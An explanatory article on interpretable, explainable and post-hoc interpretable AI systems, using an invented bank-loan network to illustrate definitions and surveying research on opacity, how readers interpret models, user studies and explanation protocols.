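# Interpretable, Explainable and Post-hoc Interpretable AI Systems

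## Three kinds of system and a loan example

Interpretable, explainable and post-hoc interpretable AI systems are artificial intelligence systems that people can understand by following how they work, by receiving an account of what they produced, or by studying them with extra tools once they are finished. The research field that develops such systems is called explainable AI (XAI). Its questions go back at least to the expert systems of the 1990s, which ran on knowledge written by people. According to *Explaining AI systems* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), an article from the French data protection authority CNIL, these questions returned in a harder form around 2016, when DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, called for work on explaining systems that learn from examples.

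Lending is a common test case. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan. The applicant, an analyst at the bank and an outside auditor all want to understand the decision, but for different reasons. The applicant can use the reasons for the refusal to strengthen the next application, or to contest a flawed premise in the hope of overturning the decision, as the computer scientist Zachary Lipton describes in the journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. The analyst has to find out whether the software is working properly on this application and others like it. The auditor cares less about this applicant than about whether the bank treats applicants lawfully in general.

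*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), a paper from IBM Research, describes a similar group of people involved in a bank loan. The refused applicant wants to hear about a few factors he could change. The loan officer wants to check a single recommendation, perhaps by looking at similar people whom the bank approved. A bank executive wants some assurance that the software relies on justifiable factors in most cases. No one kind of explanation serves all of them, and Arya and colleagues think this is one reason the field has no precise definition of an explanation.

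In an invented example, a bank scores loan applications with a neural network, a kind of program that learns from past cases. The network takes twenty features of each application as input, including income, missed payments and age of accounts. Only income and missed payments vary here, and the other eighteen stay fixed. The bank accepts any application that scores 0.5 or more.

| Income | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
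|---|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 0.6 | Accept |
| High | None | 0.8 | Accept |
| Average | Some | 0.4 | Refuse |
| High | Some | 0.3 | Refuse |

The applicant has a high income and some missed payments, so the score is 0.3 and the bank refuses the loan. A high income raises the score by 0.2 for people with no missed payments but lowers it by 0.1 for people with missed payments.

### The model and the system around it

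The network is a *model*. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as a fixed function f_θ that turns an input x into a prediction f_θ(x). Here x is the list of twenty features and f_θ(x) is the score. θ stands for the *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside the function that determine the score for each input.

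*Training* sets those numbers. The bank runs the network on old applications whose outcome it already knows, and wherever the score is wrong, the training program shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many corrections the parameters no longer change, and the bank uses the trained network on new applicants. The half point that a high earner loses for missed payments results from the old cases and these corrections, and nobody at the bank chooses it.

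Learning from data does not by itself make a model hard to understand. Gambhir and colleagues point out that classical physics models also contain parameters that scientists must calibrate from measurements, and they take it as an axiom that machine-learned models differ only in size. A lending formula with two parameters would be easy to read even if a computer had found both.

The model produces only a score. As the journal version of Lipton's essay describes, an automated decision usually comes from feeding the model's output into a separate decision rule, which here is the bank's threshold of 0.5. If the bank lowered the threshold to 0.3, this applicant would get the loan without any change to the network's parameters. A complete answer to "why was I refused?" therefore covers both the network and the threshold.

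The threshold belongs to the *system*, which is the model together with everything the bank has put around it: the online form, the decision rule, the analyst's testing tools, the letter to applicants and the documentation. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) makes much the same distinction. It defines a model as trained parameters and an architecture (the plan of the calculations that use the parameters), and a system as a model plus further components, including an interface. Under recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a model also needs additions such as a user interface before it becomes a system.

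*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* finds that most official definitions derive from those of the OECD and leave the boundary between model and system ambiguous. This makes it hard to tell which company owes which duties, or whether somebody who modifies a product has changed the model or only the rest of the system. The distinction matters more immediately for understanding a decision. An applicant may get a clear account of what happened from a system whose model nobody can follow, or only a refusal from one whose model is perfectly readable.

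### Why a large network is opaque

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome to the units in the next layer. A modest network with twenty inputs, two layers of a hundred units each and one output has 12,301 parameters. The bank could print them all, and a patient analyst could repeat the calculation for one applicant by hand and arrive at 0.3. But most of the parameters would not correspond to any concept the analyst uses. No single parameter represents missed payments, because that feature enters all hundred units in the first layer and each unit combines it with the other nineteen features.

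Berkouk and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a toy program that tells cats from giraffes. Its developer knows that giraffes have long necks, so the program measures what share of the animal's body the neck takes up and answers "giraffe" if the share exceeds 30 percent. In the example it is right only 93 percent of the time, but its one quantity and one rule both mean something to the developer. They compare it with the network that Geoffrey Hinton and his students entered in an image-recognition contest in 2012. That network had 60 million parameters, took in the images more or less as they were, and improved on the best previous error rate by about ten percentage points. One can describe everything such a network does as a very long sequence of elementary operations, but the sequence has no direct connection to any idea the developers had about cats or giraffes, so it makes no sense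 to them in advance.

A model is *opaque*, or a *black box*, when a given reader cannot follow how it gets from input to output, so opacity depends on the reader. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) distinguishes three kinds: developers cannot make sense of the computation, domain experts do not know what scientific intuition, if any, lies behind it, and ordinary users lack any commonsense understanding of it. The title of *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) had already made the point that asking whether a system is interpretable is incomplete without asking to whom.

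A system can also be opaque without using a neural network. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, count a system as opaque if its owner keeps the workings secret, as a vendor might when it licenses software to a bank. Berkouk and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Merigoux on French public administrations, some of which calculate benefits using only written rules. They still cannot explain the results, because programmers have been patching the code for decades to keep up with the law. Publishing the source code would end a vendor's secrecy, but it would do little to make the French rules understandable, and even less for the 12,301 parameters.

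### One decision or the whole model

The applicant and the auditor also differ in how much of the model they need to understand. The applicant is asking a *local* question, about one output (the score of 0.3), while the auditor is asking a *global* question, about the behaviour of the entire model.

Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues put local and global understanding on one scale in *Agent-Based Explanations in AI*. Let X be the set of inputs under study, and let Z be the part of X for which someone wants to understand the model. The understanding is most local when Z contains a single application x, and global when Z is all of X. In between, it is local to a region, such as the four applications in the table above.

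The table above covers only a small region of the possible inputs. Even if each of the other eighteen features could take only two values, there would be 2^18, or 262,144, such tables, one for each way of fixing those features. A high income might always help in some of them, so an auditor cannot learn from one table how the bank treats high earners, however carefully the analyst has checked it.

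The mistake is also easy to make in the other direction. Someone who looks at all the bank's applicants might find that income mostly raises the score, which may well be true, and then wrongly tell this applicant that a high income helped the application. The high income actually lowered this applicant's score, which would have been 0.4 with an average income and the same missed payments.

### Two acts and three classes of system

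People trying to understand the refusal rely on both interpretation and explanation. *Interpretation* is the meaning that a particular reader assigns to a model, an output or an account, and the act of assigning it. *Explanation* is an account meant to make something easier for a recipient to understand, and the act of producing and adjusting that account. An analyst who takes the drop from 0.4 to 0.3 as a sign that high earners with missed payments often defaulted in the past is interpreting. The analyst explains by writing to the applicant about it, and the applicant then interprets the letter, perhaps differently. Ciatto and colleagues distinguish the two acts in a similar way, as does Zhong (2026) in *GFGE*, a framework for describing how explanations come about.

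The two acts give three classes of system.

An *interpretable system* is one whose actual mechanism a specified reader can follow directly. The bank would have one if it replaced the network with a written rule to refuse anyone with missed payments and accept everyone else. A loan officer could apply that rule without a computer. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its credit models with logistic regression, a comparatively simple statistical formula, and gave interpretability as a reason.

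A *post-hoc interpretable system* is a trained system that people can learn something useful about through additional analysis. Here the bank keeps its network, and the analyst experiments on it. The network gives a score of 0.8 when the analyst removes the missed payments from the applicant's file, and 0.4 when the analyst leaves them in but changes the income to an average one. The analyst now knows that the first change would have reversed the refusal and the second would not, but still doesn't know how the network computes these scores. Other analyses of this kind divide the score among the features or fit a simpler model that imitates the network.

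An *explainable system* is one that itself gives recipients an account of its output that they can understand. The bank would have one if its software, without an analyst's help, attached a sentence to the refusal stating that the missed payments were decisive and that the same application without them would have passed. The network can stay opaque, and the bank would have to check separately whether the sentence matches what the network computed.

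Earlier work draws similar distinctions under varying names. Arya and colleagues distinguish directly interpretable models, post-hoc explanations produced by an auxiliary method after training, and "self-explaining" models, which generate an explanation of each output but may not be readable themselves. Doran and colleagues use "truly explainable" only for systems that produce a finished explanation by automated reasoning. If a system only shows its workings or prints helpful keywords beside its output, users must construct the explanation themselves, and those with different backgrounds may construct different ones.

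### A vocabulary without agreed meanings

Researchers were using these terms long before they had settled what the terms meant. The best-known complaint is *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), the workshop paper that preceded the journal article. Many papers declared their models interpretable without further argument. After reviewing the literature, Lipton concluded that the term was ill-defined and the claims only looked scientific. He rejected the alternative, that everybody agreed on a definition nobody had written down. The term "holds no agreed upon meaning", he wrote, yet researchers used it "in a quasimathematical way". Some meant that a person could grasp how the model worked, while others meant that one could extract something useful from it afterwards. People meet only the second standard, since they can give reasons for what they do but nobody can follow the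 workings of a brain.

Ten years later, usage is still divided. Zhong finds that some authors treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, others reverse the order, and a third group uses the words interchangeably. For Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability concerns a model's structure, and explainability concerns its connection to existing knowledge of the subject. By that definition, the bank's network could be explainable even if no applicant received an explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues that the loose terms let some of the field's defenders change their position whenever a critic comes close to refuting them.

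In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11 percent formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve, while 77 percent proposed a new method. The researchers used a language model to read the papers and agreed with 88 percent of the 25 answers they checked by hand, so the 11 percent is approximate. The error would have to be very large to change the conclusion that the field produces methods much faster than definitions.

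A vendor who promises the bank an "interpretable" lending system might be offering the written rule, the analyst's experiments or the sentence in the refusal letter, so the bank could easily pay for one when it needed another. Lipton proposed that anyone who calls a system interpretable should specify which definition they are using. A vendor who says that people can follow the model can then show them the model, while one who offers an analysis after the fact has to say what the analysis is for and produce evidence that it serves that purpose.

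## Interpretation as a reader's own act

People read a neural network only through a *representation*, a form that shows somebody a model or its behaviour. The bank's analyst might read a printout of the network's 12,301 parameters, a drawing of its units and the links between them, or the table of four scores.

To make sense of the table, the analyst has to know that each row is a kind of applicant, that a higher score is better, and that 0.5 is enough for a loan. The analyst also has to know something about lending to understand why missed payments matter. What the analyst notices depends on the task. Someone looking for faults will probably stop at the two refusals, where the applicant with the higher income has the lower score, and wonder whether something went wrong in training. Someone counting refusals would count the same rows and move on. So the meaning depends on the reader's knowledge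 and task as well as on the representation.

A reader can also get the meaning wrong. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describe a finding by Bell and colleagues about decision trees, which are charts of questions that lead step by step to a decision. The charts misled people without technical training into believing that the question at the top concerned the most important feature, when a feature further down may settle more of the cases. These readers could see the model's structure but did not know enough about how such charts work to interpret it correctly.

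Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) argue in *XAI Handbook* that people need to agree on how to read symbols. A heatmap colours the parts of an input by their importance, and red could stand for high values or low ones. Often there is no deep reason to prefer one convention, but the heatmap's maker and reader have to use the same one.

### One model, many representations

Ciatto and colleagues express interpretability as a number between 0 and 1, written I_A(X), where A is the agent, human or software, that is trying to interpret the object X. The number is high if A can give X a meaning with little mental or computational effort. Their example is the road sign, which uses symbols instead of sentences so that drivers can understand it quickly.

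I_A(X) is usually impossible to measure, because it depends on what goes on in A's mind. Ciatto and colleagues don't see this as a problem, since they only want to rank objects, and I_A(X) > I_A(Y) means that A finds X easier to interpret than Y. Suppose the table has a value of 0.7 for the analyst and the drawing of the network has a value of 0.2. Values of 0.5 and 0.4 would carry the same information, because the table would still rank higher, so it makes no sense to call the table three and a half times as interpretable as the drawing. The ranking also applies only to the analyst, and another reader might find the drawing easier to interpret.

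Their framework does not quite follow this rule. Elsewhere they call an explanation clear if it raises interpretability by more than some threshold ε, which assumes that the size of the difference between two numbers is meaningful, and not only their order. The ordering is the safer part of the proposal because it does not need this assumption.

The formula is more useful when the model and its representation have separate symbols. Let M be the model and Z, as before, the inputs in question. A representation is R = r(M, Z), where r is a way of turning a model into something people can look at. For the bank's network, one choice of r produces the drawing of units and links. Another produces a plot of income against missed payments, with a line where the score crosses 0.5. Ciatto and colleagues expect most people to find such a plot far easier to understand than the drawing, because it sums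 up what the network does. Changing r changes R but not M, so the bank can switch between the two without retraining the network, and every applicant still gets the same score.

A better picture has limits. The plot is easy to read partly because it leaves out eighteen of the twenty features. How easy a picture is to read also depends on what its parts stand for. One can draw both a decision tree and a neural network as points joined by lines, but people are likely to find the tree easier because its points stand for ideas they already have. Ciatto and colleagues think each family of models has only a few natural representations. A bank that wants to show its network as a tree must first fit a second model, a tree that imitates the network, which Ciatto and colleagues count as explanation and not interpretation.

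*How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) shows how easily changing a model's presentation can change the model itself. The paper begins with an equation that predicts loan default by multiplying 42 features, each raised to some power. The equation is fully visible but tedious to read, so the paper reduces it to shorter forms. In a worked example with three features, a scorecard gives 5 points for using a lot of one's available credit, 3 for a short time in employment and 1 for a low age, and it flags anyone with 6 points or more. A simpler tally counts how many of the three conditions hold and flags anyone with at least two. The tally therefore flags a young applicant who started work recently but uses little credit, while the scorecard gives the same applicant only 4 points and does not.

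The tally is easier to explain, but it is a different classifier, and a reader who understands it perfectly may still be wrong about the scorecard. Lumadjeng and colleagues tested each short form as a separate classifier and found that agreement with the original equation can fall faster than predictive performance. A simple rule may therefore work well without accurately representing the model it came from. In their assessment with finance professionals and AI researchers, simplifying the forms improved their perceived readability, but the preferred form varied with professional background.

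There is also some direct evidence that presentation matters. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025), 30 people, some of them AI experts, rated the interpretability of three representations of a model's output for four patient profiles. The ratings differed significantly, and the more elaborated and simplified presentation scored higher. However, this was a small convenience sample, and the ratings don't show whether participants understood the output correctly.

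### The case for calling it subjective

The most obvious difference between readers is what they know. Sokol and Flach include this knowledge in their definition of explainability: Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge). The vertical bar means "given", so understanding comes from reasoning about what is visible in a model, given what the reader already knows. They point out that anyone can see an object fall off a table, but how well people understand the fall depends on how much physics they know. A reader can understand a small decision tree if they can follow its branches and know what the features mean. If the tree grows large enough, many readers can no longer reason about it even though every branch is still visible, so an algorithm has to search the tree for them and return something short.

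The reader's purpose also matters. *Interpretable to Whom?* distinguishes six roles around a machine-learning system: people who create it, operate it, make decisions with it, are subject to those decisions, supplied its training data, or examine it from outside. In the loan case, past borrowers whose records were used in training may want to know what would happen if the bank deleted those records, and a chart of the refused applicant's scores would not tell them. Purposes can also conflict, as when a lender worries that applicants will game a system they understand too well.

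No one else can observe the meaning a reader forms. The analyst may nod at the table despite having misread it, or may understand it but be unable to explain how.

Researchers who accept all this still define "interpretation" in different ways. *Interpretable to Whom?* defines it as the understanding an agent gains of a decision's cause when given an explanation. Under this definition, the people who misread the top of the decision tree would have no interpretation of that part, because they did not understand it. Palacio and colleagues define interpretation as "the assignment of meaning (to an explanation)", which allows for misinterpretation. Taken literally, both definitions require an explanation, so someone who simply reads a two-line lending rule is interpreting only in the broader sense of Ciatto and colleagues, where the object can be anything. *Interpretable to Whom?* partly makes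 up for this by defining interpretab*ility* more broadly, to include what an agent learns from seeing a system's internal workings.

Sokol and Flach describe much the same dependence on the reader but call the result explainability. Researchers also disagree about who can be a reader. Palacio and colleagues reserve understanding for humans, and if a machine consumes an explanation, they regard it as part of a verification system. Ciatto and colleagues, by contrast, allow that software can interpret.

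The broad sense usefully covers both misreadings and unexplained models. But it also makes interpretation look like something nobody could get wrong, which prompts the objection.

### What the facts still settle

The philosopher Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, agrees that interpretability depends to some extent on the audience and has a psychological side, but denies that it is "purely subjective and untethered by facts". He considers some dependence on context harmless. The reader's question determines which information is relevant, and an expert and a layperson may need different answers to the same question. In the radical version, context also determines what counts as a correct answer. People could then declare any answer adequate if it suited them, and interpretability would become a trivial notion.

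His example is a person who asks which nearby inputs would have reversed a prediction. "Nearby" can be defined in different ways, but any adequate answer has to draw on where the model's decision actually changes. The refused applicant has the same question. Suppose the applicant sees a chart and comes to believe that a lower income would have secured the loan. The applicant has assigned a meaning to the chart, perhaps without effort, but the score with a lower income would have been 0.4, which is still a refusal.

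The formal account by Ciatto and colleagues doesn't require a new representation of a model to be accurate. Its only condition is that I_A(R′) > I_A(R), meaning that A finds the new representation R′ easier to interpret than the original R. A program that turned every model into the same green tick would satisfy this condition for most people. The account does require accuracy when one model imitates another, since the imitation's outputs must stay close to the original's.

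Räz thinks that an explanation must be both graspable by people and grounded in fact, and that these requirements are in tension. The complete history of a model's output, including all the training data and every training step, would be entirely factual but far too long for anyone to grasp. Leaving things out makes it graspable but less faithful to the facts. He also argues that what people can grasp is not purely an individual matter, because in science a community settles it by consensus, though the community may disagree or be wrong.

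The best response is to separate the reader's effort from the truth of the reader's conclusion. Both the effort and the meaning a reader arrives at vary from person to person, but once the reader turns that meaning into a claim about the model, anyone can compare the claim with what the model does. For example, a colleague can cover the score column, describe a new applicant and ask the analyst what score the network will give. Sokol and Flach likewise suggest testing understanding by questioning people, as schools do with exams, but warn that someone may reproduce a procedure correctly without understanding it.

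Researchers rarely carry out such checks, according to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025). The paper also cites earlier work in which domain experts were vastly overconfident about their understanding of methods they had helped design.

### Can people use a model they can read?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest of the tests discussed here. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people, recruited online in the United States. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. For instance, it added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000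 for every square foot.

In the experiment, some people saw a model with two features (bathrooms and square footage), and others saw one with eight. Within each group, some saw the numbers inside the model, and for others it was a black box. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The *simulation error* is the distance between their guess and the model's prediction, which is almost exactly what the colleague with the covered score column would measure. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model had a lower simulation error than the others (t(994) = −12.06, p <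 0.001). People who saw the workings of the eight-feature model had a higher error than everyone else, including those who saw no workings, apparently because there were too many numbers to use.

Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people given the readable two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people given the eight-feature black box followed theirs (p = 0.5). On average, they would have been more accurate if they had just copied the model.

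The last apartment in the test was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its predicted price was much too high. People who could see that figure stayed closer to the bad prediction than people with a black box did (p = 0.003), although one might expect the figure to help them spot the problem. The later experiments tried to find out why.

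| Experiment | Participants | Change from the first experiment | Were people who saw the workings worse at correcting the inflated price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, closer to the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

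Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the odd apartment because the model's numbers overloaded them with information. The fourth experiment fits this well, since one line of text pointing out the unusual combination of rooms removed the significant difference. In the first two experiments, people may also have anchored on their own guess of the model's prediction, in which case those who could simulate the model well would have anchored on a price that was too high.

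This is strong evidence against assuming that a readable model will make its users better at catching errors, but weaker evidence about readable models in general. The experiments tested laypeople on one kind of model and one task. The visible bathroom figure that hindered participants in pricing the odd apartment also helped the researchers design it, because they could use the figure to work out where the model would fail. They say this would have been harder with a black box.

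Correctly predicting an AI's decisions doesn't prove that a reader knows the rule behind them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. One class had a peak at a certain place and the other had a valley, and a heatmap highlighted where to look. Of the 51 people whose heatmaps highlighted the right place, 23 predicted at least 16 of 20 decisions correctly. Of those 23, 12 then described the pattern correctly, nine described a wrong one, and two described none. Some of the other 11 may have known the pattern without being able to describe it, but a test of prediction alone would have put all 23 in the same group.

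Asking people whether they understand an AI is an even worse way to measure their understanding. The two groups whose heatmaps were furthest from the right place averaged 54 and 53 percent accuracy, when guessing would give 50. Yet 40 and 37 percent of their members agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

### Readers with different expertise

If interpretation depends on what the reader knows, experts and novices should understand the same display differently. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, tested this with 410 human resources managers in Germany. The managers looked at a dashboard that ranked job applicants, first without explanations and then with one of three additions: the features that mattered for the ranking, some "what if?" cases, or the general ranking criteria. Each time, they judged five factual statements about the dashboard by answering yes,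 no or "you can't tell". Kalff and Simbeck grouped the managers by low, medium or high AI literacy, based on a self-assessment questionnaire.

| Addition | Low literacy | Medium literacy | High literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35 |
| "What if?" cases | 2.93 → 2.36 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17 | 2.68 → 2.20 | 2.48 → 2.04 |

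The figures show the average number of correct answers out of five, before and after the addition. The list of important features helped only the managers with high literacy, whose score rose by more than a point. The ranking criteria lowered every group's score. Still, the managers as a whole rated the dashboard better with each of the additions, including the criteria.

Some of the large gain in the table may just be a return to normal. Kalff and Simbeck point out that this group had an unusually low starting score, lower than the other two high-literacy groups, although the additions were assigned at random. Their measure of expertise is also doubtful. In every row of the table, managers who rated their own literacy as high gave fewer correct answers on the plain dashboard than those who rated it as low, so the questionnaire may have measured confidence as much as knowledge. The fall in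 scores with the ranking criteria is more convincing because it appears at every level of literacy, though every manager saw the plain version first and some may have tired.

Knowledge of the subject may predict a reader's understanding better than self-rated knowledge of AI does. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), experts and novices thought aloud while they produced data-analysis notebooks with AI assistance, and the researchers then tested their understanding of the result. Experts in the field averaged 51 percent, more than twice the novices' average. Four of seven experts could explain their model's features, compared with one of ten novices. Two experts and no novices noticed that their model was circular. However, three of the eight experts could not say whether the dataset contained the attrition label, a basic fact about their data. With so few participants,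 the exact percentages mean little, and the spread among the experts was almost as large as their average.

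## Explanation as an exchange with a recipient

When readers cannot make sense of a model on their own, someone else can give them something easier to read. In Ciatto and colleagues' definition of explaining, an agent takes an object X that is hard to interpret and produces another object, X′ = E(X), so that I_A(X′) > I_A(X) for some agent A. E is the explainer's method, and I_A(X) is again how easily A can give X a meaning.

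The "some agent A" in the definition doesn't have to be the recipient. An analyst might turn the bank's network into a chart that only other analysts can read, and the chart would satisfy the definition even if it meant nothing to the applicant. Ciatto and colleagues expect this to happen and suggest that the two parties then resolve the problem by communicating, as two people would.

### An accurate account and a clear one

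In most of Ciatto and colleagues' framework, the explainer produces a second model, M′ = E(M, Z), which imitates the original model M on the inputs Z. They call M′ *admissible* if Δf(M(Z), M′(Z)) < δ, where Δf measures how much the two models differ on Z and δ is a small tolerance. They call M′ *clear* for a reader A if it has a representation R′ such that I_A(R′) − I_A(R) > ε, where I_A measures how easy A finds a representation, R is the original representation, and ε is a threshold.

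They describe Δf as a difference in performance. Taken literally, this would allow a poor imitation. Two lending models that are each wrong about 10 percent of applicants perform equally well, even if they are wrong about different people. For an explanation, a better measure is how often the two models decide differently.

Suppose the analyst fits a single-rule decision tree that refuses anyone with missed payments and accepts everyone else. The analyst runs the tree and the network on 1,000 past applications, and they disagree on 80, a rate of 0.08. Among the 100 applications most similar to the refused one, they disagree on two, a rate of 0.02. With δ = 0.05, the tree is admissible for the similar applications but not for all 1,000. The analyst can use it to explain this refusal but should not tell the auditor that it describes how the bank decides in general.

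These verdicts depend on how the analyst sets δ and defines similarity. With δ = 0.1, the tree would be admissible everywhere. A broader definition of similarity might bring many more disagreements into the group.

Whether the tree is clear depends on who looks at it. The table gives invented values of I_A for the analyst and the applicant, with the gain over the network diagram in brackets.

| Reader | Diagram of the network | Diagram of the tree | The tree's rule as a sentence |
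|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 0.2 | 0.8 (+0.6) | – |
| Applicant | 0.1 | 0.3 (+0.2) | 0.7 (+0.6) |

With ε = 0.4, the diagram of the tree is clear to the analyst but not to the applicant, who says the boxes and arrows mean nothing to someone outside the bank. The analyst then writes, "For applications like yours, the bank refuses anyone with missed payments." The applicant's value rises to 0.7, so the explanation is now clear to both. The analyst has changed only the representation, so the tree's output still differs from the network's on two of the 100 similar cases.

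Strictly, the definition requires only that a clear representation of M′ exist. On that reading, the tree was clear to the applicant even before the analyst wrote the sentence, because somebody could have written it. A bank that wants to know whether its applicants understand their refusals should apply the test to the representation they receive.

### The request-and-response protocol

The applicant's objection and the analyst's new sentence illustrate, on a small scale, a protocol that Ciatto and colleagues sketch for future work. The exchange begins when the recipient asks for an explanation or the explainer offers one. The two want to reach a shared understanding of how the model M behaves on some data X. Until then, the recipient knows that behavior only through a representation R = r(M, X).

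The explainer, who may have more data than the recipient, can respond by showing the same model differently, as R′ = r′(M, X′), where X′ is the larger set of data. The explainer can also produce a simpler model, E(M), and show that instead, as R″ = r″(E(M), X′). The recipient then gives feedback, and the next round may cover one part of the explanation at a different level of detail or restart the whole explanation.

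Ciatto and colleagues add a stopping rule so that the exchange doesn't go on forever. With one explainer and one recipient, it ends when the explainer has reached the most detailed representation, announces that there is no more information, and declares that the explanation has failed. If several recipients understand an explanation differently, Ciatto and colleagues suggest defeasible reasoning, in which people can withdraw a conclusion when new information counts against it. Several explainers could also support one another.

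The applicant needed less detail, but the rule for a single recipient assumes that a confused person needs more. An analyst who followed the rule would move closer each round to the most detailed representation of the network, a printout of all 12,301 parameters, and the explanation would get worse each time.

The protocol also lacks a matching rule for deciding when an explanation has succeeded. Ciatto and colleagues think both sides will probably be satisfied once the recipient finds X′ as easy to interpret as the explainer does, but neither can observe how easy the other finds it. In practice, the exchange will often end when the recipient stops asking questions, which may happen because they understand, are tired, or only think they understand. The German managers who rated a dashboard more highly after an addition that lowered their scores would probably have asked no further questions.

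### Zhong's scheme

Zhong describes a similar exchange in the October 2026 paper on GFGE, but includes what happens before the explainer says anything. The paper's *Interpret/Explain Schema* uses two terms from research on knowledge management. *Sense-reading* is interpreting information one receives, and *sense-giving* is giving meaning to information for someone else. An analyst reads evidence from the data, the model and its output, then selects some of it and presents it as an account. The recipient reads that account with different background knowledge and may ask a new question.

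Zhong splits the question into its type, its target, the contrast and any constraints. The applicant's first question is a "why" question about the refusal, in contrast to an acceptance, and has no constraints. If the applicant reads the analyst's sentence and then asks how to get accepted next time, that is a "how to" question, constrained to changes the applicant can make.

After round t, an updating rule U uses the feedback f_t to turn the question q_t and its context c_t into a new question and context: (q_{t+1}, c_{t+1}) = U(q_t, c_t, f_t). The analyst then repeats whatever analyses the new question requires. Zhong leaves the choice of U to each application.

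The analyst cannot answer the new question with the existing evidence. Removing the missed payments from the file raises the score from 0.3 to 0.8, but the applicant cannot go back and pay on time. Zhong makes the same point about counterfactuals, which describe a changed case with a different outcome. Even if the search for a counterfactual is fully documented, there may be no evidence that anyone could make the change.

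To expose such gaps, Zhong attaches a record to every claim, listing its source, the operation that produced it, its assumptions and its limitations. In the letter to the applicant, the analyst can select and rephrase recorded claims but cannot add new ones. To promise that a year of on-time payments would be enough, the analyst would need a record showing how the network scores someone with that history.

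Because of the records, Zhong's scheme applies more widely than the definition of admissibility, which covers only explanations that are themselves models. The analyst's comparison between 0.3 and 0.8 is not a model, but a colleague can trace it to two runs of the network and repeat them. However, Zhong tested only whether the scheme can describe existing methods, and says that whether a recipient understands the result is an empirical question.

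### What people want from an explanation

Neither framework addresses in much detail why people ask for explanations. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveys more than 250 publications on this subject from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He concludes that everyday explanations are contrastive, selected and social.

Explanations are *contrastive* because people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. The question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the alternative, or *foil*. In Miller's invented example, a person asks a program why it labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle. The program answers that the animal has eight legs, whereas beetles have six.

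For the loan applicant, a different foil can change the answer even though the score stays the same. If the applicant asks, "Why did the bank refuse me rather than accept me?", the answer is the missed payments. But suppose the applicant asks why a neighbour with an average income and the same missed payments scored higher, at 0.4. The answer is then the applicant's high income. A letter about missed payments would be true but would not explain the difference between the two scores.

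Contrasts can also save the explainer work. The essay *Explainable AI* (2017) cites an argument by the philosopher Peter Lipton (not Zachary Lipton, who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for every cause. The explainer needs to understand only the difference between the two cases. In the comparison with the neighbour, the analyst can ignore everything the two applications have in common.

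Not all philosophers accept that explanations have to be contrastive. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), David-Hillel Ruben doubts that causal explanations have to be, and thinks that traditional theories could handle contrasts anyway, without a special theory. Whichever theory is right, the person writing the bank's letter has to find out which comparison the applicant has in mind.

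Contrastive explanations are also easy to confuse with counterfactual ones. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) defines a counterfactual explanation as one that describes a small change in the input that would lead to another outcome, and a contrastive explanation as one that clarifies the difference between two outcomes. The distinction blurs when there are only two possible outcomes, as when a loan is either accepted or refused. If the bank could also offer a smaller loan, a refused applicant might ask why it had not done so, and describing the smallest change that would have secured the full loan would not answer that question.

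Explanations are *selected* because people rarely expect a complete list of causes. People pick one or two, and Miller warns that cognitive biases influence the choice. The program in Miller's example mentions the spider's legs but not its eyes, although the number of eyes differs too. In the loan case, the refusal depends on both the missed payments and the bank's choice of threshold. A letter listing only the missed payments makes the refusal look like entirely the applicant's doing. The tree's low rate of disagreement with the network would not reveal this omission.

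Miller adds that statistics are unsatisfying as explanations unless they come with a cause. Telling the applicant that the tree matched the network in 98 of 100 similar cases may make the rule more believable, but it gives no reason for the refusal.

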